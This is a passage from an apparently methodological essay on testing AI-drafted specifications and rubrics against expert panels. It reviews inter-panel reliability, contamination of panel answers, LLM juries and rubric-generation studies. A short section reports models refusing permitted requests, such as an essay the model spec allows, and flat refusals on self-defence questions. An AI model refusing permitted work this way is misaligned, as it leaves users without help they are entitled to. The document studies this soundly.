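Other studies report much higher figures. In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the questions behind six published sets of expert recommendations, on subjects such as concussion and low back pain. It reproduced 95 per cent of the experts' conclusions. They then put the 20 questions on chronic insomnia to six new experts, and the model's answers matched the general direction of the experts' answers on 95 per cent of the questions.

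The second result is 19 questions out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 75 to almost 100 per cent. The measure was also more lenient than in the breast cancer study. It counted agreement in direction, meaning that both sides favoured or both opposed a statement, whereas the St. Gallen models had to pick the same option as the panel from as many as seven. When Oseledchyk and colleagues accepted either of the panel's top two answers, their figures rose to between 77 and 89 per cent.

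The choice of questions probably matters even more. The St. Gallen panel votes on questions because the evidence is ambiguous, while published recommendations are often the statements that survived a consensus process. If a list contains only statements that experts accepted, a model that endorses everything will agree with the experts on every item. The surgeons' list of 166 items revealed this tendency to endorse everything because it included 68 items on which they had reached no consensus. Researchers comparing an AI with a panel on values should therefore mix the clauses the panel rejected with the ones it adopted.

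Speed and Metwally say the model lacks the experts' practical experience, and they propose it as an aid to panels rather than a replacement. A single facilitator prepared the questions, prompted the model and analysed its answers, so a second, independent analyst would have made the 95 per cent figure more convincing.

### Answers the model may have seen

A model can agree with a panel because its reasoning is similar to the panel's or because it had access to the panel's answer. Speed and Metwally limited Gemini to sources from before each panel started work, or from at least nine months before publication if they didn't know when the panel started. This restricts what the model may cite, but it can't remove what the model learned in training, and all six sets of recommendations were already public. The new insomnia panel doesn't solve this problem, because its questions came from one of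 those published studies and the new experts may well have agreed with the original experts.

The breast cancer study was better protected against the models having seen the panel's votes. The detailed vote counts came out only after the models had answered, and Oseledchyk and colleagues searched all 324 responses for references to the conference and found none. However, the experts had voted about six months earlier, and the models could search the web. Some responses cited guidelines published after the cut-off date the models had been told to observe. For one model, the record showed only that it had searched, not what it had found.

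İyigün and colleagues turned off web access and asked the models what they remembered about the surgeons' consensus. None could give its publication details. GPT-5.2 correctly reported that 92 per cent of the surgeons had endorsed one item, but it gave the same figure for an item the researchers had made up. Without the invented item, the correct answer would have looked like recall. The test is still weaker evidence than it seems that the models had not been exposed to the consensus, because a model can learn a panel's opinions without being able to reproduce its percentages.

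Researchers sometimes give the model the panel's answer themselves. A group of surgeons asked GPT-5.1 for guidance on hernias that form beside a stoma, a surgical opening for the bowel. They gave it 52 papers and the European guideline with which they later compared its advice, and told it not to copy the conclusions. The advice matched fully or almost fully in six of nine areas. The differences are more informative than the matches, because the model had been given the panel's view and still differed from it. Most arose where the panel had made no recommendation because the evidence was very weak, and the model tended to make a cautious one, such as monitoring hernias that cause few symptoms.

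In the Vía RICA study, the model received the panel's evidence but not its recommendations. This fairly tests whether an AI can turn a given body of evidence into guidance, but not whether it would have found that evidence, since the experts had already selected the 617 relevant articles. The equivalent for a specification would be to give the model the panel's notes on which considerations matter, so the panel would already have made much of the moral judgment. The modest score is more informative than a high one would have been, because the model missed many of the panel's points even with this help.

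A panel writing a specification for an AI can avoid most of these problems by inventing new test cases. The experts would vote in private, and the researcher would collect the AI's answers, with its web access turned off, before anyone published the votes. The researcher could also include older cases with published expert verdicts. If the AI agreed with the panel on 90 per cent of the older cases and 65 per cent of equally difficult new ones, the 65 per cent would be the figure to trust.

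## Why a single expert panel is a weak reference

Even on newly written cases, a figure of 65 per cent measures only how well the AI agrees with one group of people. If the researcher had recruited nine other experts with the same qualifications, the AI might have scored quite differently with the same draft. Measuring that difference requires putting the same cases to several panels, which is rarely done because it is expensive.

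### Three panels for the same operation

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, tested whether separate panels using the RAND/UCLA method produce similar ratings. In this method, experts rate cases from 1 to 9, discuss them and rate them again. The study covered hysterectomy (removal of the womb) and coronary revascularisation (restoring blood flow to the heart by bypass surgery or by widening an artery). For each procedure, the team drew three panels of nine from experts nominated by specialty societies, using stratified random sampling to keep the mix of experts similar. Each panel rated the same scenarios independently.

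The team used the ratings to detect overuse (patients who get an inappropriate procedure) and underuse (patients who don't get a necessary one). They didn't assess underuse of hysterectomy.

| | Agreement between pairs of panels (%) | Kappa for all three panels |
|---|---|---|
| **Coronary: inappropriate or not** | 95, 94, 96 | 0.52 |
| **Coronary: necessary or not** | 93, 92, 92 | 0.83 |
| **Hysterectomy: inappropriate or not** | 88, 70, 74 | 0.51 |

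The coronary panels agreed on about 95 per cent of scenarios about overuse, yet their kappa was no better than that of the hysterectomy panels, who agreed far less often. This is because the coronary panels rarely judged the procedure "inappropriate". If they were equally strict, the published figures imply that each panel gave that verdict in about 55 of every 1,000 scenarios. Two panels that picked their 55 at random would still agree on about 896 scenarios, nearly always because neither had picked them. The real panels agreed on about 950, which is just over half of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

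By the same calculation, one panel called 55 scenarios inappropriate, and another agreed on only about 30 of them. "Necessary" was a much more common verdict, and when one panel gave it, another agreed about nine times in ten. If a specification rarely forbids anything, two panels could likewise agree on 95 per cent of test cases while disagreeing about nearly half of the prohibitions.

Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's criteria to patients who had undergone the procedures. The share of cases classed as inappropriate varied by 100 per cent, so it could be twice as high under one panel's criteria as under another's. The share classed as necessary varied by 20 per cent. The team called the method "far from perfect" and advised against using its criteria alone to direct the care of individual patients.

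*The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity* (Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012), a later and more favourable review of 37 studies, reported kappas between panels of 0.52 to 0.83 for bypass surgery and hysterectomy. That is almost exactly the range from 1998, for much the same operations, and Shekelle is one of the review's authors, so it is hardly independent confirmation. The review also reported that repeated ratings matched the original ones with a kappa of 0.64 to 0.81, so some of the disagreement between panels may be inconsistency that would appear even if the same people rated the cases twice.

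### How specialty shifts the ratings

Shekelle's panels came from the same nominations and had a similar mix of members. Panels with a different mix of members can differ more, and in a predictable direction. In *Effect of Specialty and Nationality on Panel Judgments of the Appropriateness* (Bernstein, Lazaro and colleagues, 2001), 13 heart surgeons and cardiologists from five European countries rated 842 indications. The surgeons rated angioplasty, in which a cardiologist widens the artery with a balloon, 0.64 to 1.22 points lower than the cardiologists, depending on the patient's condition. They rated bypass surgery, which surgeons perform, 0.59 to 0.69 points higher. One point on the nine-point scale is enough to move a median from 6 to 7, which changes the rating from "uncertain" to "appropriate".

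Nationality made little systematic difference, although Spanish panellists were keener on angioplasty for three of the four conditions. With only two or three people per country on average, this is weak evidence that nationality doesn't matter.

A preference for one's own treatment also appears outside heart disease. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* (Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues, 2016) describes a comparison of two panels on spinal manipulation for back pain. People who used the treatment considered it appropriate for more conditions than people who didn't.

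*Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) compared a panel of eye surgeons and other ophthalmologists with two mixed-specialty panels, one that met and one that worked by post. The ophthalmologists called surgery inappropriate in 0.4 per cent of 2,894 scenarios, and the mixed panels in 6.6 and 7.3 per cent. Composition seems to explain this difference. But when the researchers applied the ratings to 1,020 real operations, the postal panel differed from the other two. It rated 70 per cent of the operations as appropriate and 26 per cent as uncertain, while the other panels each rated 92 per cent as appropriate.

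Real patients fell into only 259 of the 2,894 scenarios, so two panels can agree on most scenarios and still disagree about the ones that occur. The postal panel may have been cautious because it did not meet, but its different membership could also explain the caution.

### Agreement between panels as the yardstick

An AI that agrees with an expert panel at a kappa of 0.5 may be doing as well as a second panel would. If panels A and B agree with each other at 0.52, and the AI agrees with each at 0.50, these scores give no reason to prefer either panel to the AI. But if the two panels agree with each other at 0.83, 0.50 is a poor result for the AI.

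The second panel has to rate the same cases as the first. A researcher can't apply the kappa of 0.52 from heart patients to an assistant's conversations, because kappa depends on how common each verdict is.

Leaving out one expert at a time, as in the alternative annotator test, doesn't replace a second panel. The members of one panel may have heard the same discussion, read the same briefing and come from the same professional circle. Any shared influence of this kind makes them agree more with one another and makes an outsider look worse by comparison.

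### Separating cases, panels and members

Generalizability theory can measure how much the choice of panel matters. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, treat it as one of three prominent theories of measurement. It divides the variation in scores among several sources at once, called facets, while classical test theory estimates one source of error at a time. Examiners use generalizability theory when experts set the pass mark for a test. Clauser, Kane and Clauser (2019), in *Examining the Precision of Cut Scores Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, point out that differences between judges, and possibly between panels, add error to the pass mark.

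Suppose several panels of nine rate a large set of cases about reluctant users, from 1 (leave the user alone) to 9 (urge the user again). No panel is stricter than another overall, but they differ in which cases they consider urgent. The researcher calculates three variances from these invented ratings:

- Members of the same panel rating the same case have a variance of 4.5.
- Different panels' averages for the same case have a variance of 2.0.
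- Panel averages across all the cases have a variance of 4.0.

Averaging over nine members reduces the variance within panels to 4.5 / 9 = 0.5. The panels' averages would have this variance even if the panels differed only in which individuals happened to sit on them. Their actual variance is 2.0, so the other 1.5 comes from something the members of each panel share. Subtracting 2.0 from the total variance of 4.0 leaves 2.0 for real differences between cases.

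The reliability of the reference is the share of its variance that comes from the cases:

reliability = cases / (cases + panels / number of panels + members / total number of experts)

For one panel of nine, this is 2.0 / (2.0 + 1.5 + 0.5) = 0.50, which is also the expected correlation between two such panels.

| Reference | Reliability |
|---|---|
| **One panel of 9** | 0.50 |
| **One panel of 18** | 0.53 |
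| **One panel of 90** | 0.56 |
| **Two panels of 9** | 0.67 |
| **Three panels of 6** | 0.73 |

Adding 81 members to one panel helps less than convening a second panel of nine. If a doctor opens the discussion with a story about a patient who died after refusing help, the whole panel may become more inclined to urge such patients to accept help, including the added members. A separate panel hears different stories, so averaging the two panels partly cancels the effect. Three panels of six look better still, but only if small panels are no easier to sway than large ones, which the calculation assumes.

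Using a single panel as the reference also limits how well an AI can score. Even a judge who knew the average rating every possible panel would give to each case would correlate with one panel of nine at only √0.50 ≈ 0.71, because the rest of the variation in that panel's ratings is specific to that panel. An AI that scores well above this has probably picked up the panel's own leanings, perhaps by reading its guideline. An AI that scores 0.6 does better than a second panel would, but perhaps only because its ratings are less noisy.

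Whether a panel's leanings count as error depends on what the panel represents. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* explains that a facet is random if other conditions of the same kind could replace the ones in the study, and fixed if the study includes every condition that matters. A company that has promised to follow its own ethics committee can treat the committee as fixed, because its only aim is to match that committee. If the panel represents expert opinion in general, another panel could take its place, so the leanings peculiar to it count as error.

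Researchers can separate more facets in the same way. *Possibility of using the yes/no Angoff method as a substitute* groups 15 panellists by four specialties for 360 exam questions, to separate differences between specialties from differences between colleagues. But none of this reveals a bias that every panel shares. If all doctors underestimate how much patients dislike being nagged, panels of doctors will agree closely, and the calculation will attribute their shared mistake to the cases.

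### A second human panel and a jury of models

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) offers a rare comparison of an AI with a second human panel. The study used records from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Panels of two senior specialists agreed on a diagnosis for each of 300 patients, then scored one model's diagnosis of the same patient from 1 to 5 on several qualities. A jury of three models from 2025 (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) also scored the model's diagnoses, using the panels' diagnoses as the reference. Other human panels re-scored 30 of the model's diagnoses. The table shows how closely the scores from the jury and the second human panels agreed with those from the first panels.

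| | Rank correlation: jury | Rank correlation: second panels | Weighted kappa: jury | Weighted kappa: second panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis** | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| **Alternative diagnoses considered** | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| **Reasoning** | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| **Patient safety** | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The jury came much closer to the first panels' ranking of the diagnoses. Its lead on kappa was small because it was about a point stricter on average, and kappa penalises such gaps. The jury's figures also rest on ten times as many diagnoses, so a companion paper by Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, compares the two on the same 30. The jury still had the better rank correlation on every quality in at least 75 per cent of random resamples of the cases. On kappa, it was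 slightly behind for the diagnosis itself and tended to be ahead on the other three qualities. Not all of these differences are statistically significant.

This doesn't show that the models judge better than doctors. The jury's score was an average of three ratings, which removes some noise. The second panels also worked without the patients' files, which the first panels had studied in detail. The jury had no files either, so comparing it with the second panels is reasonably fair, but a second panel with full information might have agreed more closely with the first. Still, a researcher who required a kappa of 0.8 would have rejected the jury, even though the human panels reached about half that value at best.

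Rouillard and colleagues also counted severe errors, where the first panel considered a diagnosis dangerous and another judge rated it at least three points safer. The rate was 4.2 per cent for the jury and 16.7 per cent for the second panels. Those panels scored only 30 diagnoses, so their rate reflects at most five errors. In one case counted against the models, the first panel had mistakenly marked a diagnosis down for omitting tuberculosis, which was listed.

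The models also shared mistakes. At least one model made a severe error on eight diagnoses, and a majority did on five of those. In the worked example's terms, the jury is a single panel with its own leanings, so adding a fourth similar model might improve it very little.

Bassett and colleagues then had the most senior doctors rediagnose the 20 cases on which the models and the original panels disagreed most. The jury scored the models and the original panels against the new diagnoses. Nine of the ten models had a higher average than the panels, but the probability that a model was ahead exceeded 95 per cent only for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Bassett and colleagues conclude that comparing a model with a single panel can understate its performance where the diagnosis is most uncertain.

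That is plausible, but the test favoured the models. The team had picked cases where most of the models contradicted the panel, and a panel is more likely to be wrong in those than in ordinary cases. The senior doctors also saw the models' diagnoses before giving their own, so they may have anchored on them. To avoid both problems, a researcher could add cases where the panel and the models agreed, and have the senior doctors give their diagnoses before seeing anyone else's.

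### Two oncologists and 50 cases

*OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for molecular tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists match cancer treatments to a tumour's genetics. It contains 500 invented lung cancer cases, each with a proposed drug. The official label for each proposal is supported, partially supported (reasonable, but an oncologist should review it), unsupported, or insufficient information to decide.

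Two oncologists labelled 50 of the cases without seeing the official labels or each other's. Oncologist A matched the official label in all 50 cases, and Oncologist B matched it in 34, with a kappa of 0.55. An AI that reproduced every official label would therefore score 100 per cent with A as the reference and 68 per cent with B.

A and B hardly disagreed about unsupported proposals, since B recognised 19 of the 20. But B agreed with only one of the ten labels of "insufficient information". In seven cases A followed the benchmark's definitions, which require details such as previous treatment, while B considered the genetic evidence sufficient. In three others they differed on whether an approved drug is fully supported if it may not be the best choice. Similar disputes would arise over a specification, for example about how much an assistant must know about a user before giving advice.

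The team had chosen 30 of the 50 cases because AI systems disagreed about them, so two oncologists would probably agree more often on ordinary cases. A's perfect score shows that someone else can apply the definitions consistently, but not that the definitions are right. The team also wrote a rule-based program that reached a kappa of 0.83 on these cases, well above B's. Ashrafi and colleagues don't treat this as independent validation, because they had used the cases while refining the program. The program followed their definitions more closely than B did, but that doesn't mean its answers were clinically better. Before recruiting a panel, a researcher should decide whether its members will apply given definitions or use their own judgment, and tell them which.

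### Famous experts and study authors

Using one eminent person as the reference is riskier than using one panel. Chan, Brindis and colleagues (2011), in *Concordance of physician ratings with the appropriate use criteria for coronary revascularization*, asked 85 cardiologists to rate 68 indications that an official panel had also rated. The cardiologists' median ratings matched the panel's category for 84 per cent of the indications. Individual cardiologists' agreement with the panel, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.05, barely better than chance, to 0.76. If a researcher had used one of these 85 as the standard for an AI, the result could have depended heavily on which one they picked.

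The comparison of GPT-4o with the New York Times's ethics columnist also relied on a single expert. Researchers can fix this by having several ethicists answer the same dilemmas and reporting where the columnist's and the model's answers each fall among theirs.

A researcher can also tilt the reference by sitting on their own study's panel. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested whether models noticed when part of the user's last message in a health conversation had been deleted. Two independent clinicians and the author, also a physician, judged 50 of the answers. The author agreed with one clinician on 47 answers and with the other on 40, while the two clinicians agreed with each other on only 37 (kappa 0.47).

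The clinicians differed from the author on 3 and 10 answers, and from each other on 13, so they never both disagreed with the author on the same answer, and the majority verdict matched the author's all 50 times. The three worked separately, so this could be a coincidence, but the choice of reference affected the results. Four AI judges were all clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, by 14 to 32 percentage points, but only one of them was clearly more lenient than the other clinician.

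Afrasyab's solution is to use the two independent clinicians as the main reference, report each separately and treat the majority verdict as secondary. Keeping authors off the panel would be simpler still, and they could still explain what their statements mean. But panels often include them. In *Consensus on early detection of disease progression in patients with multiple sclerosis*, three of the 15 experts who rated the statements had helped to draft them.

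### Old panels and missing groups

A panel's verdicts also go out of date. Coulter and colleagues report that the US National Institutes of Health regarded consensus statements from its conferences as historical documents after five years, but rarely updated them because of the cost. An AI may contradict an old panel because it was trained on newer research. Guidance on AI systems can go out of date even sooner, because an assistant that can book an appointment raises questions that a panel on chatbots never considered. The researcher should record the date of each verdict and ask a few current experts to mark the cases where something important has changed, then drop those cases or have a panel rate them again.

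The way a panel is recruited can leave out the people its guidance affects. *Appropriateness of Ketoanalogues of Amino Acids, Calcium Citrate, and Inulin Supplementation* used a panel of kidney doctors, nutritionists, pharmacologists and other professionals, who were recruited through contacts and referrals and paid by a company for their time. Such a panel may judge the evidence well, but it can't speak for patients on how much inconvenience a treatment is worth. A second panel recruited the same way wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would leave out patients too.

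One remedy is to bring the missing views to the experts. In *The impact of patient preferences and costs on the appropriateness*, two panels that had rated cases for spinal treatments in 2015 met again more than two years later and rated the same cases after seeing what patients preferred and what the treatments cost. This separates the effect of the new information from the original judgment, although only the experts rated the cases. For a clause about overriding a user's wishes, it would be better if a separate panel of patients also rated them. If the patients and doctors disagree, the researcher should report the AI's agreement with each group instead of averaging the two.

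### When there is money for only one panel

People who have organised a panel may consider running several a luxury. Clauser, Margolis and Clauser (2014), in *An Examination of the Replicability of Angoff Standard Setting Results*, consider stable results across panels an important part of the case for a pass mark, but name high cost as the obstacle to checking for them. A single panel is still much better than none. Coulter and colleagues cite research showing that RAND panels vary much less than doctors who decide alone. Lawson and colleagues report that heart patients whose treatment fitted a panel's classification tended to have better outcomes, so a panel's verdicts can be useful even if another panel would have changed some of them.

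This is a good defence of using one panel to guide practice, but only a partial defence of using one to test an AI. If the same panel scores two AI drafts on the same cases, its leanings affect both scores, so the difference between them is more trustworthy than either score alone. This may not hold if one draft shares the panel's leanings, for instance because the model learned from the panel's earlier guidelines. A single panel gives much weaker grounds for rejecting an individual clause than for comparing drafts. Shekelle and colleagues similarly warned against using one panel's criteria alone to decide an individual patient's care.

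The objection also overstates how much an improvement would cost. A researcher who can afford 18 experts can split them into two panels with different facilitators. In the worked example, this raises reliability from 0.53 to 0.67 without hiring more experts. The second panel also doesn't need to rate every case. Bassett and colleagues spent about $40 per case on their two-person panels in South Africa, so 100 extra cases would have cost about $4,000, though specialists charge more elsewhere.

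Thirty cases are too few to measure how well two panels agree. If both verdicts are equally common and the panels agree on 75 per cent of the cases, kappa is 0.5, but with 30 cases its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. With 100 cases the interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.67, which is narrow enough to show that requiring a kappa of 0.8 is unrealistic. If 100 cases are too expensive, the researcher can still publish the AI's agreement with the one panel, but has no basis for calling a kappa of 0.5 a failure.

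## What happens when the guidance is applied

Besides measuring how closely an AI's verdicts match a panel's, a researcher can compare how the two specifications affect a model's behavior. The researcher runs the model on the same set of conversations twice, once with each specification, and compares what it does. Differences in wording then matter only if they change the model's decisions. If the panel writes "urge the user again" and the AI writes "repeat the advice", the model may act the same way under both. But if the AI's clause lacks the panel's exception for users who have already refused twice, the decisions may differ in one out of five conversations.

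The method is partly circular because someone still has to judge which decisions were better. The panel will tend to prefer the decisions that its own clauses produce, and the model that drafted the other specification may favour its own too. Some decisions have results that anyone can check, such as whether users whom the assistant left alone later needed emergency care. For the rest, the researcher can use judges who wrote neither specification and don't know which one produced each decision, though these judges will still have values of their own.

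Most experiments of this kind use rubrics, because a model acting as a grader can apply one to an answer in seconds.

### The criteria that models leave out

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics on 1,147 pairs of answers. The team, mainly from City University of Hong Kong and Tencent, took the pairs from existing datasets in which people had already chosen the better answer. They kept difficult pairs, such as those where the worse answer was much longer or better formatted. Two annotators wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. The rubrics were therefore tested against preferences that the rubric writers hadn't supplied.

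Seven models had to pick the preferred answer with no rubric, with a model-generated rubric, and with the human rubric. The table shows the success rates of four of them. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| | No rubric (%) | Generated rubric (%) | Human rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| **GPT-5.1** | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
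| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Replacing the generated rubric with the human one raised accuracy by 22 to 28 points for all seven models. Generating more criteria didn't help. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed at about 57 per cent however many generated criteria it used, but reached 75 per cent with just two randomly chosen human criteria. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary requests, because the team picked pairs whose surface features mislead graders.

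In this study, agreement with the human rubrics means the share of human criteria that a generated rubric also contains. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26 and 54 per cent, and the best method started from general criteria that people had selected. Between 54 and 76 per cent of the generated criteria matched no human criterion. The paper calls these hallucinations, which is too harsh because a criterion the annotators left out may still be sensible. However, the accuracy figures suggest that the extra criteria added little here.

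The models' rubrics often left out criteria about whether a task is possible, when to refuse and what information is missing. In one example, a user asks what savings of 120,000 will come to in 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that invents a rate of 3 per cent scores higher than one that asks. On safety questions, Gemini 3 Flash picked the preferred answer 25 to 29 per cent of the time with generated rubrics and about 90 per cent of the time with human ones. This is a problem for AI-drafted specifications, because when to refuse and when to ask are among the main things a specification has to define.

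Even with the human rubrics, most of the models were wrong on 15 to 18 per cent of the pairs. In one pair, the grader noted that an answer failed a compulsory criterion but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. No change to the criteria would have prevented that mistake.

### The same accuracy from different decisions

Later in 2026, *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues) almost closed the gap. The paper argues that a model asked for a rubric describes good answers in general, whereas a grader needs criteria that separate two similar answers. The system therefore learned from about 36,600 pairs of answers with known preferences. A model proposed criteria that distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one, and the system learned how much weight to give each criterion and which requests it suited. With gpt-oss-120b as the grader, accuracy on RubricBench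 was 82.8 per cent, compared with 83.1 per cent for the human rubrics and 59.0 per cent for rubrics the grader wrote itself.

The learned and human rubrics had nearly identical scores but were often right on different pairs. In 152 pairs only the learned rubric led to the right answer, and in 155 only the human one did, so they differed in correctness on more than a quarter of the pairs. On safety questions the learned rubrics were still behind, at 84 per cent against 93. In another case, a user wanted a personal statement polished. The learned criteria favoured a tidy list of suggestions, while the human rubric required the revised text.

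Much of the accuracy came from the weights. When Sun and colleagues kept the selected criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy fell to 64.3 per cent.

The learned rubrics may also have done well partly because their training data reflected the raters' preferences. The training pairs came from HelpSteer3, which is also one of RubricBench's sources. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping texts, but this doesn't remove the preferences that raters in the two sets share. The result is good evidence that AI can work out criteria from a large record of human choices, but weaker evidence that it can write criteria for a new question on which nobody has made a choice.

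### Closer wording and worse grading

*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026), a study from Emory University, compared generated rubrics with the ones physicians wrote for HealthBench. The open model Qwen3-14B wrote the rubrics without examples, with 20 random examples of physicians' rubrics, or with 20 from similar questions, which is the method the paper is named after.

To measure agreement with the physicians, Dhole and Agichtein compared the wording and meaning of the generated criteria with those of the physicians' criteria. They also had a grader score one physician-written answer to each of 300 questions under both the generated rubric and the physicians' rubric. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43 without examples, 0.47 with random examples and up to 0.55 with similar ones.

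Rubrics that more closely resembled the physicians' didn't always produce more similar scores. Dhole and Agichtein also trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for writing rubrics like the physicians'. On these questions, the trained model's criteria were closer to the physicians' than criteria written with random examples, by every measure of wording and meaning. Yet the correlation between scores fell to 0.33, lower than when the model was given no examples. A researcher who compared only the clauses would have preferred the rubrics that graded less like the physicians'.

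One of the rubrics written without examples reads plausibly but scores answers badly. The question comes from someone in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit, who asks what to do about complications. Five criteria add a total of 17 points for good advice, such as recommending transfer to a better-equipped facility. The other five deduct a total of 17 points, but the model worded most of them as good behaviour too. For example, an answer that "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care" loses 5 points. An answer that does everything the ten criteria describe therefore scores 0.

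Unlike a human reader, a grader that adds up points would not guess what the model meant. Similar slips may explain why the physicians' answers scored just below zero on average under rubrics written without examples, compared with 0.37 under the physicians' own rubrics.

The second measure is circular in the way described above. It gives the physicians' rubrics a perfect 1 by definition, so a generated rubric that produced more sensible grades than theirs would score lower for the difference.

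### Training a model on generated rubrics

In October 2026 the company Handshake AI published tests of its own system in *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026). The system drafts five rubrics for a task and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. A model then writes deliberately poor answers that the rubric might not catch, another model points out their faults, and the system turns those faults into new criteria. Finally, it removes criteria that the weak model meets clearly more often than the strong one, or that an evasive answer could satisfy.

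Here, alignment with expert rubrics means that the generated and expert rubrics rank answers to the same task in a similar order. Eight models answered each task, a grader ranked their answers under each rubric, and the team averaged the correlations between the two rankings. The average across four benchmarks was 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best rival method. This can't be compared with Dhole and Agichtein's 0.55, which came from answers to different questions. Neither study measured how closely two experts' rubrics would agree, so it's unclear how much room for improvement remains.

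Tkachenko and colleagues also gave the pipeline expert help, including physicians' example answers for HealthBench and experts' step-by-step reasoning for legal and financial tasks. On RubricBench, where it had no such help, the preferred answer scored higher in 59.8 per cent of the pairs with clearly different scores, compared with 59.3 per cent for the next best method. The gap with human rubrics on those difficult pairs had hardly narrowed.

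To test the effects more directly, the team trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 health prompts, using scores under Rubricon's rubrics as the reward. They trained an identical copy with the best rival's rubrics. A grader scored both models' answers to 500 other prompts under the physicians' rubrics. The Rubricon model scored 4.5 per cent higher than the copy and 20.5 per cent higher than before training. Its advantage remained when two other models acted as graders.

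The published differences imply scores of about 0.61 before training, 0.70 with the rival's rubrics and 0.73 with Rubricon's, so the rival's rubrics produced about three quarters of the improvement that Rubricon's did. The experiment did not include a third copy of the model trained on the physicians' own rubrics. If that copy had also scored 0.73, the generated rubrics would be about as useful as expert ones for training this model; at 0.85, they would be a cheap but clearly worse substitute. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the generated rubrics.

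### Conflicts that a specification doesn't settle

A rubric covers one request, but a specification has to work even when its own principles conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated hundreds of thousands of requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user about to address the board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. The researchers, several of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, put the requests to twelve models, and a model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The twelve models' answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

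Models from different companies may diverge because their companies want different things, so it is more informative to compare five OpenAI models that should all follow the Model Spec. Three judge models checked each answer against the Spec, and the majority verdict determined whether it complied. All five models failed in 1.1 per cent of randomly chosen scenarios, but in 5.1 per cent of those on which they strongly disagreed with one another.

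Such cases revealed several kinds of fault in the text. Some principles contradict each other. Under the Spec, the assistant must assume good intentions and also avoid enabling harm, so if a request could serve either research or an attack, both helping and refusing break a rule. Other principles are ambiguous. For example, it is unclear what an objective point of view requires on whether a firm should charge less in poorer regions. Others lack detail. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, some models flatly refused, while others refused but suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges passed all the answers, so the Spec gave no reason to prefer the more helpful refusals.

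The judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48 per cent of answers and the other two judges to about 36 per cent. They disagreed, for example, about whether a homeschooling plan that leaves out evolution is factually inaccurate. Some apparent violations therefore depend on how a judge reads the Spec, though such disputes are also a sign that its text is unclear.

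Looking for disagreement between models also misses faults they share. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Spec says no topic is off limits. Zhang, Sleight and their co-authors treat this as a tension in the Spec between factual accuracy and presenting every perspective. But the models may just have ignored an instruction that was clear enough.

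### Using disagreement to repair the text

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes work at Cisco that uses disagreements between models to revise definitions of harmful content, such as harassment. Models from different companies label the same conversations using the same definition. When two models disagree, an AI traces the disagreement to a section of the definition and drafts a change, which a person accepts or rejects. The definition of harassment eventually grew to more than 300 lines.

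The definitions were then tested on conversations that had not been used to edit them. With a one-paragraph definition, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations about whether someone intended harassment. With the long version, they disagreed in 0.4, a 57-fold reduction and the largest in the study. For hate speech, which is easier to define briefly, the disagreement rate fell from 2.9 to 0.6 per 1,000.

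Clear guidance can still be bad. A definition that told models never to flag anything would eliminate disagreement. Some of the drop in disagreement may have a similar cause, because the long definition excludes fiction and insults aimed at the AI, which leaves fewer conversations for models to disagree on. The models' labels also came closer to those of human annotators, but the annotators had read the long definition too, so this isn't independent evidence that the definition covers the right conversations.

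The remaining disagreements had different causes in large and small models. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of those between the strongest models and found that most were ambiguous cases in which each model cited a different provision of the same document. GPT-5.4 Nano, a much smaller model, mostly reacted to alarming words and overlooked the exceptions that followed. In 93 per cent of its disagreements with Opus, Nano flagged something that Opus did not. Editing the text could settle disagreements between the strongest models, but adding more exceptions could make the smaller model's disagreements worse.

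### Principles that models follow

Kyrychenko and colleagues, who found that models followed negatively worded principles better, also tested small models. They trained one version of Llama-3-8B on 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution and another on 15 of them, selected statistically to avoid redundancy. For each principle, a separate copy of Llama then compared the trained models' answers with the original model's.

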